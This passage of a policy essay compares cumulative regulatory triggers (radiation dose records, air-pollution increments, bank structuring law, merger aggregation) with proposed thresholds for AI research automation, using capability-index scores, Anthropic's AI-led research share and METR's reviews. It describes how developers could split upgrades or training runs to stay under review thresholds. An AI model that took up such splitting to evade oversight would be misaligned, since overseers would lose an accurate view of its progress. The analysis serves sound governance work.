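According to Kriha and colleagues, employers could also record very low doses as below a reporting level instead of giving a number. If that level is a tenth of the 5 mSv at which monitoring begins, a worker's record could omit up to 0.5 mSv a year, or 20 mSv over forty years. Employers would have to report an unplanned dose above the annual limit only if the five-year total also exceeded 250 mSv. A worker with no exposure for four years could then receive 80 mSv by mistake without triggering this reporting requirement.

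The NRC says existing radiation programmes would comply with the new rules without changes, so the effect on doses will depend largely on what employers choose to do. In February the NRC planned to publish the final version on 23 November 2026. By September it had moved the date to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). No final rule had appeared by 24 November, so ALARA still applied.

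### Air pollution: one allowance for many companies

A radiation dose limit applies to one person, while the US Clean Air Act uses running totals for places. Congress created a permit programme in 1977 to stop companies from polluting clean areas right up to the national air quality standards. Under the programme, pollution in those areas may rise by only a fixed amount, called an increment, above a baseline.

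For nitrogen dioxide, the national standard is an annual average of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. The increment is 2.5 micrograms in large national parks and wilderness areas and 25 in most other places. States can ask to put an area into a third class, with an increment of 50.

Suppose an ordinary area has a baseline of 30 micrograms. Its air may rise by 25, to 55, even though the national standard would permit 100. If one new plant adds 12 micrograms and a second adds 9, only 4 remain. The developer of a third plant that would add 6 has to reduce the plant's emissions, persuade another polluter to cut theirs, or build elsewhere. The national standard also applies, so an area that starts at 85 can rise by only 15.

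The baseline for an area is set when the first company applies for a major permit there after a date fixed in the rules (8 February 1988 for nitrogen dioxide). After that, even emissions from small sources and extra traffic count against the allowance. Regulators estimate how much emissions have changed since the baseline was set and use a computer model to calculate the effect on the air, so they do not need to know exactly how clean the air was at the time.

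But regulators sometimes excuse a plant from the full calculation if its contribution is small. A common cut-off for nitrogen dioxide is 1 microgram per cubic meter. Thirty plants that each added 0.9 micrograms in the same place would add 27 micrograms in total, more than the entire increment. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down such exemptions for fine particles, after the Environmental Protection Agency conceded that they left regulators too little freedom to demand a full calculation when the increment was nearly used up. A cumulative rule that ignores small contributions can fail in the same way as a per-step trigger.

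A shared allowance also favours whoever uses it first. The land-disturbance cap in British Columbia avoids this in part by reserving half the allowance for established companies. If AI developers shared a limit on research automation, each would have a reason to automate early, before rivals used up the allowance. A separate limit for each company would avoid that race, but the industry's combined pace could still increase as more companies joined.

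### Can anyone add up research automation?

To limit a running total, reviewers need a quantity they can measure, add up and connect to harm. Radiation dose meets all three requirements well enough. The speed of AI research has problems with each, the most obvious being that it has no agreed unit.

Speed-ups multiply, but if reviewers add their logarithms, the arithmetic works much like a dose record.

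A more serious difficulty is that one speed-up can bring the next one sooner, whereas one radiation dose does not make the next arrive faster. Suppose a company needs three months of research at its original pace for each 15% gain in research speed. If later gains require no more work than the first, the second takes only 2.6 months and the third 2.3. The company doubles its pace in 11.6 months instead of 15, and doubles it again in less than six. If each gain requires 15% more work than the last, the extra work cancels out the faster pace and every gain takes three months.

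Reviewers need to know whether a company's gains are speeding up or slowing down, as well as their total. A company that has doubled its research pace may have years to prepare for the next doubling if each gain is harder to achieve than the last, but only months if gains are coming faster each time.

Nobody has an equivalent of the linear model for AI research either. Radiation scientists could study people who had received high doses and extrapolate downwards. No company has yet gone through the runaway acceleration that the thresholds are meant to prevent, so we have no comparable data to extrapolate from.

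The harm may not be linear. In the earlier example of a company that needs five months to prepare safeguards, little goes wrong until research runs at 2.4 times its old pace, when safeguards begin to arrive late. This resembles skin damage from radiation, which occurs only above a threshold dose, more than it resembles cancer. If most of the danger begins at such a point, a limit on the current pace makes more sense than a limit on the accumulated total.

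Three other quantities look easier to add up.

| Unit | Can reviewers measure it? | Do equal steps have equal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from company records | No, because better algorithms get more from each operation |
| Capability-index points | Partly, since the answer depends on the tests | Unknown |
| Share of research led by AI | Only with agreed definitions of tasks and of leading them | No, later percentage points can matter much more |

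Training compute is the easiest to measure and its operations can be summed, but the total does not reflect their combined effect. Two models trained with 10^25 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 2 × 10^25. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a given amount of compute will achieve what took nine times as much two years earlier. A fixed limit would therefore permit more capable models each year. Reviewers could weight compute by algorithmic efficiency, much as radiation specialists weight absorbed dose, but they would have to keep re-estimating the weights.

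A capability index, such as the one the research group Epoch AI publishes, combines results from many tests into a single score. Reviewers could add up the gains of successive models, so that five 3-point gains make 15, if the scale stays the same when new tests replace old ones. But a 3-point gain might have no effect on research at one level and allow agents to work unsupervised at another. An index also measures only the model, so it would not show the effect of running ten times as many copies.

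The share of research led by AI is closest to what the thresholds are about, but it still gives a misleading total because equal increases in the share can speed up research by very different amounts. Suppose research consists of equally long tasks that people do one after another, and AI completes its share almost instantly. The speed of research is then 1 divided by the share that people still do. Raising AI's share by ten percentage points from 40% to 50% makes research 20% faster, from 1.67 to 2 times the original pace. The same increase from 80% to 90% doubles the speed, from 5 to 10 times the original pace.

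Real research is less orderly, because AI's work takes time, people work in parallel and companies invent new tasks as old ones become cheap. But the last tasks left to people can still delay everything else, so a company that reports steady growth of ten points a year could be approaching a sudden acceleration.

None of these units would be enough on its own to set a cap. Compute and index scores are useful supporting evidence, and the share of research led by AI would be a good early warning if the company kept the same list of tasks and the same definition of "led". A cap on any of them would have to rest on a judgement about acceptable risk, without the kind of evidence that supports a radiation dose limit.

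### Rules that do not need a perfect unit

Some features of radiation protection would be useful even without a unit like the sievert for AI research. One is setting limits over several periods at once. A company might have to call in reviewers if its research became more than 25% faster in a quarter, more than 50% faster in a year, or twice as fast as in a fixed reference period. A sudden gain of 30% would exceed the quarterly limit. Steady growth of 15% a quarter would exceed the yearly limit in the third quarter. Growth of 7% a quarter would stay under both limits, since it amounts to only 31% a year, but would reach the fixed limit in the eleventh quarter.

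Employers of radiation workers also have to act long before a worker reaches the limit. Training begins at 2% of the annual limit and individual monitoring at 10%. An AI company that began measuring only when it suspected a doubling would be too late to record its starting pace. A company could instead begin measuring immediately, bring in outside reviewers at a speed-up of, say, 20%, and have its safeguards ready at 50%.

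Listing these duties in advance would work better than telling companies to keep automation as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC found that instruction hard to enforce even with a standard unit of dose and a price for avoiding it. AI companies would have neither, and they want automation for its own sake, whereas no employer wants radiation. Lyman's warning still applies, because a company with only a ceiling to obey has little reason to stay well below it. Duties that become more expensive at each level would give companies a reason to stay lower.

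The records should also carry over when ownership changes. A company can buy a rival, license another developer's agents or move its researchers into a subsidiary, just as a contractor can move to another plant. If the count restarts each time, the total is of little use. An outside registry could keep the history of each research operation, including the methods behind each estimate, so that later reviewers know which figures they can combine.

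The American rule for missing dose records would be easy to adapt. If a company could not document how much its research had accelerated in a quarter, reviewers would assume the largest increase the quarterly limit allows. With a limit of 25% a quarter, three undocumented quarters would count as a speed-up of 1.95 times and four as 2.44 times, well past a doubling. Companies would have a strong reason to keep good records.

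## Adding up transactions and punishing deliberate splitting

A bank customer who wants to stay below a reporting limit can make several small deposits instead of one large one. US law addresses this with two rules that people often confuse. The aggregation rule requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions, whatever the reason for them. The structuring offence makes it a crime for a customer to split transactions to avoid a report.

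### The bank's count and the customer's crime

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the aggregation rule of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches and count weekend deposits towards the next business day. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 at another branch on Monday is therefore treated as having deposited $11,000 on Monday. Banks total cash in and cash out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day need no report.

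The count restarts every business day, so a customer can stay under the threshold by spreading transactions over several days. Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the person also breaks another federal law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

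Suppose a customer has $29,700 in cash and deposits $9,900 on each of three days. The bank files no cash report, because no day's total exceeds $10,000. If she split the money to prevent a report, she has committed a crime, even if she earned all of it lawfully and used a different bank each day. She has done nothing wrong if she deposited the cash as her shop took it in, at about $9,900 a day. Depositing the whole sum at once would also have been legal, though the bank would have reported it.

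| Cash deposits | Must a bank file a cash report? | Has the customer committed structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 on Monday | Yes | No |
| $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of one bank on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows they are for the same person | Only if she split them to avoid a report |
| $9,900 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No | Only if she split them to avoid a report |
| $9,900 at each of three banks on Monday | No | Only if she split them to avoid a report |

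Casey Paul, a Florida plasterer, tested the difference between the two rules in court. In 1987, expecting the tax authorities to come after him, he exchanged a $74,500 cheque for eight smaller ones, six of them for $9,800 each, and cashed them on different days. After a thief stole the cash, he told a detective that he had been avoiding the $10,000 limit. He later argued that structuring had to happen within a single day, because banks added up transactions only within a day. Judge Eschbach (1994) of the federal appeals court rejected this, writing that whether a bank had to file a report was irrelevant to whether a customer had unlawfully split a transaction.

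Banks also have to look for splitting that the daily count misses. They must file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a customer designed them to avoid a report. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) tells banks to design their monitoring to catch splitting over several days as well as within one. But a suspicious pattern does not prove that the customer meant to avoid a report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should look at the account's history and find out more before it concludes that she was structuring.

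### What a prosecutor has to prove

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but not a payment by cashier's cheque. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Since the banks had to report large cash transactions too, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each one.

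Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid reports, but said he had not known that this was illegal. The law at the time punished people who violated the rule "willfully". According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, appeals courts had agreed on how to read that word until 1993, when one of them let defendants argue that they had not known the law. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four, holding that the government had to prove he knew structuring was unlawful.

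Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion pointed out that people split cash for many reasons, and that the government's reading would make all of them criminals. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse.

Congress preferred the government's reading. In September 1994, eight months after the judgment, it gave structuring its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that a person knew banks must report large transactions and split transactions intending to prevent a report, but not that the person knew splitting was a crime. The offence is now much easier to enforce, and it also covers Justice Ginsburg's shopkeeper.

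### The cost of relying on patterns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could also seize money it suspected a customer of structuring, without charging anyone with a crime. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined how the IRS used this power between 2012 and 2014. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations in which structuring was the main reason for a civil seizure. After excluding five that did not fit and 23 they could not classify, they found that 252 of the remaining 278 (91%) involved money from lawful sources.

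The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million although the auditors found no evidence of any offence apart from the alleged structuring.

Agents usually relied on the pattern of deposits to justify a seizure and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late. The agencies also had a financial interest, since state, local and other federal agencies received 44% of the $57.5 million forfeited in such cases from 2012 to 2015.

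A person can illegally split lawful money, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. In his reply, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, wrote that the law did not distinguish between lawful and unlawful sources and that his agents had never violated it. But the programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that measure it mostly seized money from the wrong people.

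The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in 2015. The Taxpayer First Act of July 2019 put a similar restriction into law. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The act left the offence in place, so a prosecutor can still charge someone who structured lawful earnings.

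American guidance has become more cautious as well. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators told banks that deposits close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report. A bank needs reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. It does not have to document its reasons for not filing.

The $10,000 limit still applied in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress he was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. In some places, FinCEN has lowered the limit. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that makes money-changers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico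 report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Each order lasts at most 180 days unless FinCEN renews it. A temporary lower limit lets officials watch smaller transactions where they expect trouble, without having to prove anything about a particular customer.

### Linked transactions in the European Union

European law relies more on deciding which transactions belong together. Under the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, businesses such as banks, notaries and casinos must check a one-off customer's identity and background once a transaction, or several linked ones, reaches a threshold, which is generally €10,000 but €1,000 for money transfers. Transactions are linked if they have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics in common, over a specific period.

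That definition leaves a lot open. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), which the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority published in February, lists signs that a business should consider. They include:

- the same person makes or receives the payments;
- the customers are relatives or business partners, or act together;
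- the customers use the same device or internet address;
- the payments are instalments for one purchase;
- one transaction cannot go ahead until another is complete.

None of these proves a link, and transactions can be linked without any of them. The business does not have to show that anyone meant to avoid a check.

The draft leaves the period flexible for most businesses but specifies a rolling month for currency exchange, money transfers and some crypto services. Suppose a customer sends €400 to the same relative on 5 March, 20 March and 2 April. A rolling month includes all three payments, and their total of €1,200 is above the €1,000 threshold for a check. Counting by calendar month would give €800 in March and €400 in April, both below the threshold.

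The Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL, 2026) passed on complaints that firms often can't apply the criteria without asking customers for more information. The draft partly addresses this by requiring firms to consider family ties or shared devices only if they already have the information or should have it under other rules. This weakens the check on customers the firm knows little about. According to National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* (2026), AMLA announced its final version on 1 October 2026 and sent it to the European Commission, which still has to adopt it.

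### Merger rules that look back two or three years

Competition authorities use much longer periods. Under the EU's Merger Regulation, companies must notify the European Commission of an acquisition if their sales are large enough. One test requires at least two of the companies involved to have EU sales of more than €250 million each. When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side.

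A company could therefore avoid notification by selling a division to the same large buyer in three pieces, each with EU sales of €100 million. The regulation prevents this by treating transactions between the same parties within two years as a single transaction, dated to the last one. At the third sale the pieces add up to €300 million, and the companies must notify the Commission of all three sales if the other tests are also met. The rule applies regardless of why the companies sold in stages, so the Commission does not need to investigate their reasons.

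The EU rule would not cover a buyer that acquired three similar businesses from three different owners. Australia's merger law, which became mandatory on 1 January 2026, covers that case. It adds together a buyer's acquisitions over three years if the businesses sell the same or competing products, whoever owned them before. Under the thresholds at its launch, a buyer had to notify the competition authority if it and the target had combined Australian sales of at least 200 million Australian dollars and the target had sales of at least 50 million. Suppose that every nine months a company with sales of 300 million buys another rival with sales of 15 million. The fourth purchase comes after 27 months and brings the total to 60 million, so the company must notify the authority. The authority may then consider the combined effect of all four purchases, not only the last.

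A buyer can still stay below this threshold by spacing out its purchases. If the same company buys one such rival every thirteen months, any three-year period contains at most three purchases, with total sales of 45 million. After ten years it could own ten of them. The five-year radiation limit has the same weakness.

But both merger rules apply the same threshold to the total as to a single purchase, so a company gains nothing by splitting a purchase within the window. The cash rule does this too, though its window is only a day. If a company could take one step of 20% without a review but two steps that add up to 50%, it would gain by splitting, and a 20% limit on the total would remove that advantage.

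### Most gradual automation is not evasion

An AI company that improves its models by 15% at a time is usually making the largest improvements it can and deploying each one when it is ready. A rule modelled on the structuring offence would not cover this, because the company did not split a larger upgrade to avoid review. Yet after five upgrades, its research would run at twice its original pace, just as it would if the company had split them deliberately.

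A look-back window would count the upgrades regardless of motive. The table compares the two kinds of rule for a company that must call in reviewers when research speeds up by more than 20%. The window is one year, the same 20% limit applies to the total speedup within it, and a review restarts the count.

| What the company does | Rule against deliberate splitting | One-year look-back window |
|---|---|---|
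| Makes research 15% faster every quarter, on its normal schedule | No violation | Review at the second upgrade (32%) |
| Divides a 40% upgrade into two of about 18%, a month apart, to avoid review | Violation, if a regulator can prove the purpose | Review at the second part (40%) |
| Puts the same two parts into use thirteen months apart, to avoid review | Violation, if a regulator can prove the purpose | No review |
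| Makes research 3% faster every quarter | No violation | No review |

The thirteen-month delay is probably not a serious threat, because a company that waits that long to use a finished upgrade slows its own research and may fall behind its competitors. Growth of 3% a quarter triggers neither rule but would double the pace of research in six years, so the company would still need a limit measured from a fixed reference point.

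The window should roll, as in AMLA's draft. If reviewers counted by calendar quarter, a company could make research 20% faster at the end of March and another 20% faster in early April. Research speed would rise 44% within a couple of weeks, but neither quarter's increase would exceed 20%.

A look-back rule also has drawbacks. The company in the first row would face a review every six months, for upgrades that may all be harmless. A higher limit would reduce the work, but if it applied only to the total, companies could again benefit from splitting their upgrades. A shorter review might be a better compromise, because the seizure cases suggest that the acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of triggering the rule. Officials should need much better evidence to order a seizure than a review, because a needless seizure can ruin a small business, while a needless review takes up some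 weeks of staff time.

### When a company does split on purpose

A rule about purpose would still help against deliberate evasion. A company might split a release into smaller updates because its own forecast shows that the whole would require a review, or split a training run to stay below a compute limit. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already add up much of the compute that one developer puts into one model. But like the daily cash count, these rules don't cover every case, and a ban on deliberate splitting could apply to cases they miss without lawmakers having to predict every method.

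The history of the structuring offence offers some guidance on how to write such a ban. Large AI companies know which thresholds apply to them, so it would rarely matter whether a prosecutor had to prove that knowledge. The dispute would be about why a company split a release. The company could say it did so to test the release more carefully, or because half of it was ready early, and this would often be true. Staged releases can be good safety practice, so a rule that deterred companies from using them would do harm.

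Internal documents, like Boeing's minutes about MCAS, could sometimes show whether splitting was deliberate. A regulator with access to release plans and forecasts might find equally clear evidence. A series of improvements that each measure 19% would be a good reason to ask questions, but it would be no more conclusive than a series of $9,900 deposits. FinCEN's guidance and the IRS's experience both suggest that regulators should investigate before imposing penalties, and that officials should not profit from the fines.

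### Training runs split between cloud providers

Developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, which puts those companies in a position a little like a bank's. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies should verify who their largest customers are, keep records and report high-risk ones to the government. Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), describing cloud companies as record-keepers and verifiers that could also help enforce the rules.

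A customer who divides work between providers weakens any scheme of this kind, because each provider sees only its own share, just as each of three banks sees only $9,900. Most of the remedies researchers discuss involve collecting and sharing information. Providers would check identities to a common standard, including who controls a customer's subsidiaries, and report large users to a public body. That body could combine the figures from several providers, as a bank does for its own branches.

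Suppose the reporting limit is 10^25 operations, and a customer uses 4 × 10^24 with each of three providers. If providers report only customers above the limit, the public body receives no reports. If they report every customer above a tenth of the limit, the body receives three reports and finds a total of 1.2 × 10^25. It would still have to find out whether the customer ran one large project or three unrelated ones. Many companies use several cloud providers because of price, reliability or a shortage of chips, so the body should ask the customer about the total before concluding that it split a project to avoid reporting.

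These proposals are better suited to finding an unknown developer of a large model than to measuring research automation. The leading developers are already known, and some run their own data centres. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not whether the customer's agents are answering questions from the public or designing the next model. To find out, it would have to inspect confidential work much more closely, which customers would resist.

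### Who would have a bank's knowledge?

The cash rules work because a bank is separate from its customer, can count the money it handles, and faces penalties if it fails to report. Inside an AI company, the people who measure the pace of research are employees of the company that would have to undergo the review, so they lack the bank's independence.

Cloud companies are more independent, but not completely. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Banks also profit from their customers, which is one reason the law makes reporting mandatory.

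Employees know far more. An engineer may know that managers divided an upgrade to avoid a review, or that a supposedly minor tool now does half of her team's work. SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A rule against splitting could extend that protection to reports of deliberate evasion. But people mostly report what seems wrong to them, so a long series of ordinary upgrades may go unreported.

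An outside evaluator with permanent access would come closest to the bank's position. METR has shown that outsiders can estimate a company's acceleration from internal data, but METR depended on what Anthropic agreed to provide. An evaluator would need a continuous record of new models, tools and agent numbers to add up steps as they happen, and would also need the plans and forecasts behind those steps to detect deliberate splitting.

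American banks have to add up only the transactions they know about, which is reasonable because they cannot track what their customers do elsewhere. If an AI company had to count only the speed-ups it knew about, it could keep its total low by not measuring them. The wording in AMLA's draft would work better for AI companies because it covers information that a firm has or should have. Under that wording, a company that gave its researchers a thousand new agents and never checked how much faster they worked would have broken the rule.

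## A cumulative trigger for AI research automation, worked through

An outside evaluator who had all this information would still need a rule for when to act. The table gives an illustrative rule that combines features of the regimes above. No regulator or company has adopted it, and better data might change its numbers.

| Part | Illustrative rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The company's whole research operation, including unreleased models, tools and agents | Reviewers who look at one model miss what surrounds it |
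| Reference | For assessments, the situation at the last full assessment; for the ceiling, the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | A last-assessed reference avoids repeated reviews, while a fixed one limits the total |
| Quantity | Capability-index points, the share of research that AI leads, and the pace of progress | Each can miss a change that another detects |
| Window | None, but a full assessment is due at least every six months | Old steps never drop out of the count against the ceiling |
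| Consequence | A full assessment with outside review after a rise of 5 index points or 10 percentage points; a 60-day hold once the pace has doubled | Stricter measures need stronger evidence |
| Record-keeper | An outside evaluator with permanent access to the company's data | The company has an interest in the result |

During a hold, the company could not put new models or additional agents to work on research, except for safety research.

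Five index points correspond to four or five months of progress at recent rates. The ten-point limit on the share is more arbitrary, because nobody has enough data to connect that share with harm.

The fixed period is the one METR used when it measured Anthropic's recent progress, so reviewers already have an estimate to start from. But staff had AI coding tools at the time, so the comparison leaves out any speed-up those tools had already produced. On the other hand, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster than it is.

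### The trigger on record scores

Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index to compare models released far apart in time, even when the newer ones get nearly full marks on older tests. The highest score on the index rose 24.3 points, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

No new record beat the previous one by as much as 5 points, so a 5-point trigger would never have prompted a review if each record holder had been compared only with the one before. The same trigger would have prompted four reviews if each had been compared with the last one assessed.

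| Model | Date | Score | Next assessment due at |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (starting point) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 147.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | About 148 | About 153 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 163.6 |
| Anthropic's model of 1 September | September 2026 | Above 163.6 | Above 168.6 |

GPT-6 Astra followed within days, but its 167 points were not enough for a fifth assessment.

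The last row depends on how reviewers treat models released on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro together, and Epoch AI gives the Pro version 161.3 points. If reviewers treat the two as one step and use the better score, the next assessment is due at 166.3 instead of 163.6. Anthropic's model falls short of that, so Astra triggers the assessment instead. The date hardly changes, but the duty passes to another company. A rule should therefore treat same-day releases as one step from the start, since a company could otherwise choose which of two models to present first.

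These records come from several companies, but the illustrative rule applies to one company at a time. Combining them hides some large steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 in February 2026, 5.9 points more than Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.5, which would have been enough to set off even a per-step trigger. The step is much smaller in the combined records because Google and OpenAI already had models that scored closer to 155.6.

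The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence intervals are 156.4 to 165.9 for GPT-5.5 and 150.9 to 160.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. They overlap, and each is wider than the 5-point trigger. The gap between the models is probably more certain than either score, because some errors affect both in the same way, but the intervals don't show how much more certain.

Epoch also revises its estimates as new test results arrive. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160. A later edition has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Such revisions could matter because GPT-5.5 passed its trigger by only 0.2 points. Reviewers should take both scores from the same edition, and a later revision should not cancel an assessment already under way.

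But an error does less damage under a cumulative trigger than under a per-step one. If reviewers had scored GPT-5.5 half a point too low, they would have missed the trigger for that model but caught it for GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, because the missing half-point would still count toward the next model's total. A per-step trigger compares each model with the one before, so an increase that reviewers miss once is never counted.

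A more serious limit is that the index measures what a model can do in tests, not how much research its copies do. A public index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and they mattered most to its own research. An outside evaluator would have to test them on the same scale.

### The share of research that Claude leads

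Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

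IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the share. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

If the February share counts as 1%, the share rose by 25 percentage points in six months. A 10-point trigger would have required two assessments under either of two simple assumptions about how the share rose.

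| Assumed growth from February to August | Assessments due with a last-assessed reference | Assessments due if each month is compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts, about 4.2 points a month | May (13.5%) and August (26%) | None |
| Equal proportions, about 72% a month | July (15%) and August (26%) | August only |

In the second case, the share is still below 9% in June but triggers both assessments within the next two months. A company that measured its share only twice a year would learn at the same time that it had passed both limits. Monthly figures would be much more useful, even if they were rougher.

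Reviewers cannot infer from the share how much faster research has become. Under the earlier simple model, in which AI finishes its share instantly, a 26% share would make research 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller because people still have to supervise. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so they could lead more tasks without finishing many more of them.

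The result also depends on the list of tasks. If Anthropic draws a new sample each time, and staff have added many small tasks that only an AI would do, AI's share will rise even if people do as much of the old work as before. Economists avoid this problem by using standard lists such as O*NET, which describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI has made a similar list for AI research, which it calls a first attempt. Reviewers could keep one version fixed for comparisons over time and use an updated version alongside it.

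Anthropic has suggested that other companies could calculate the same index with outside validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That would help, but the companies would first have to agree on the tasks and a grader. A grader from one company may score that company's agents differently from another company's.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

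The illustrative rule would have required a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published one in its February 2026 risk report. The company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field.

METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but did not think its evidence supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was reassured by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

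METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In the simple model, research runs five times as fast as before while people still do a fifth of the work, and a threshold set at full automation would miss this speedup. The illustrative rule therefore includes the pace of progress as well as the share of work.

Anthropic's August report addressed acceleration and found no sustained doubling due to AI. METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have met the early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

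Later estimates were higher. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and Infobae reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's own estimate in November was 1.9. Adjacent figures differ by only 12% or 13%, so a reviewer who compared only those would see little change, although the highest is 27% above the lowest. Research may not have sped up that much between the documents, because the 1.5 was a minimum and METR counted more models.

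METR's estimate would be hard to use as a precise limit. Infobae reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. In the first case, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

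The cause is uncertain too. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it. Anthropic's August finding and METR's November estimate are therefore closer than they look, because the finding concerned a doubling due to AI and the estimate covered the whole increase. But Anthropic's threshold does not require AI to account for the whole doubling.

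The ceiling in the illustrative rule applies regardless of what caused the fast pace. Reviewers can measure the pace with some difficulty, but estimating how much of it comes from AI, staff or computing power takes much more guesswork. A fast pace also leaves less time to prepare safeguards, whatever its cause. However, a company could face a hold after hiring hundreds of researchers, so the evaluator should be able to shorten the hold if AI clearly had little to do with the increase.

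### Other measures of automation

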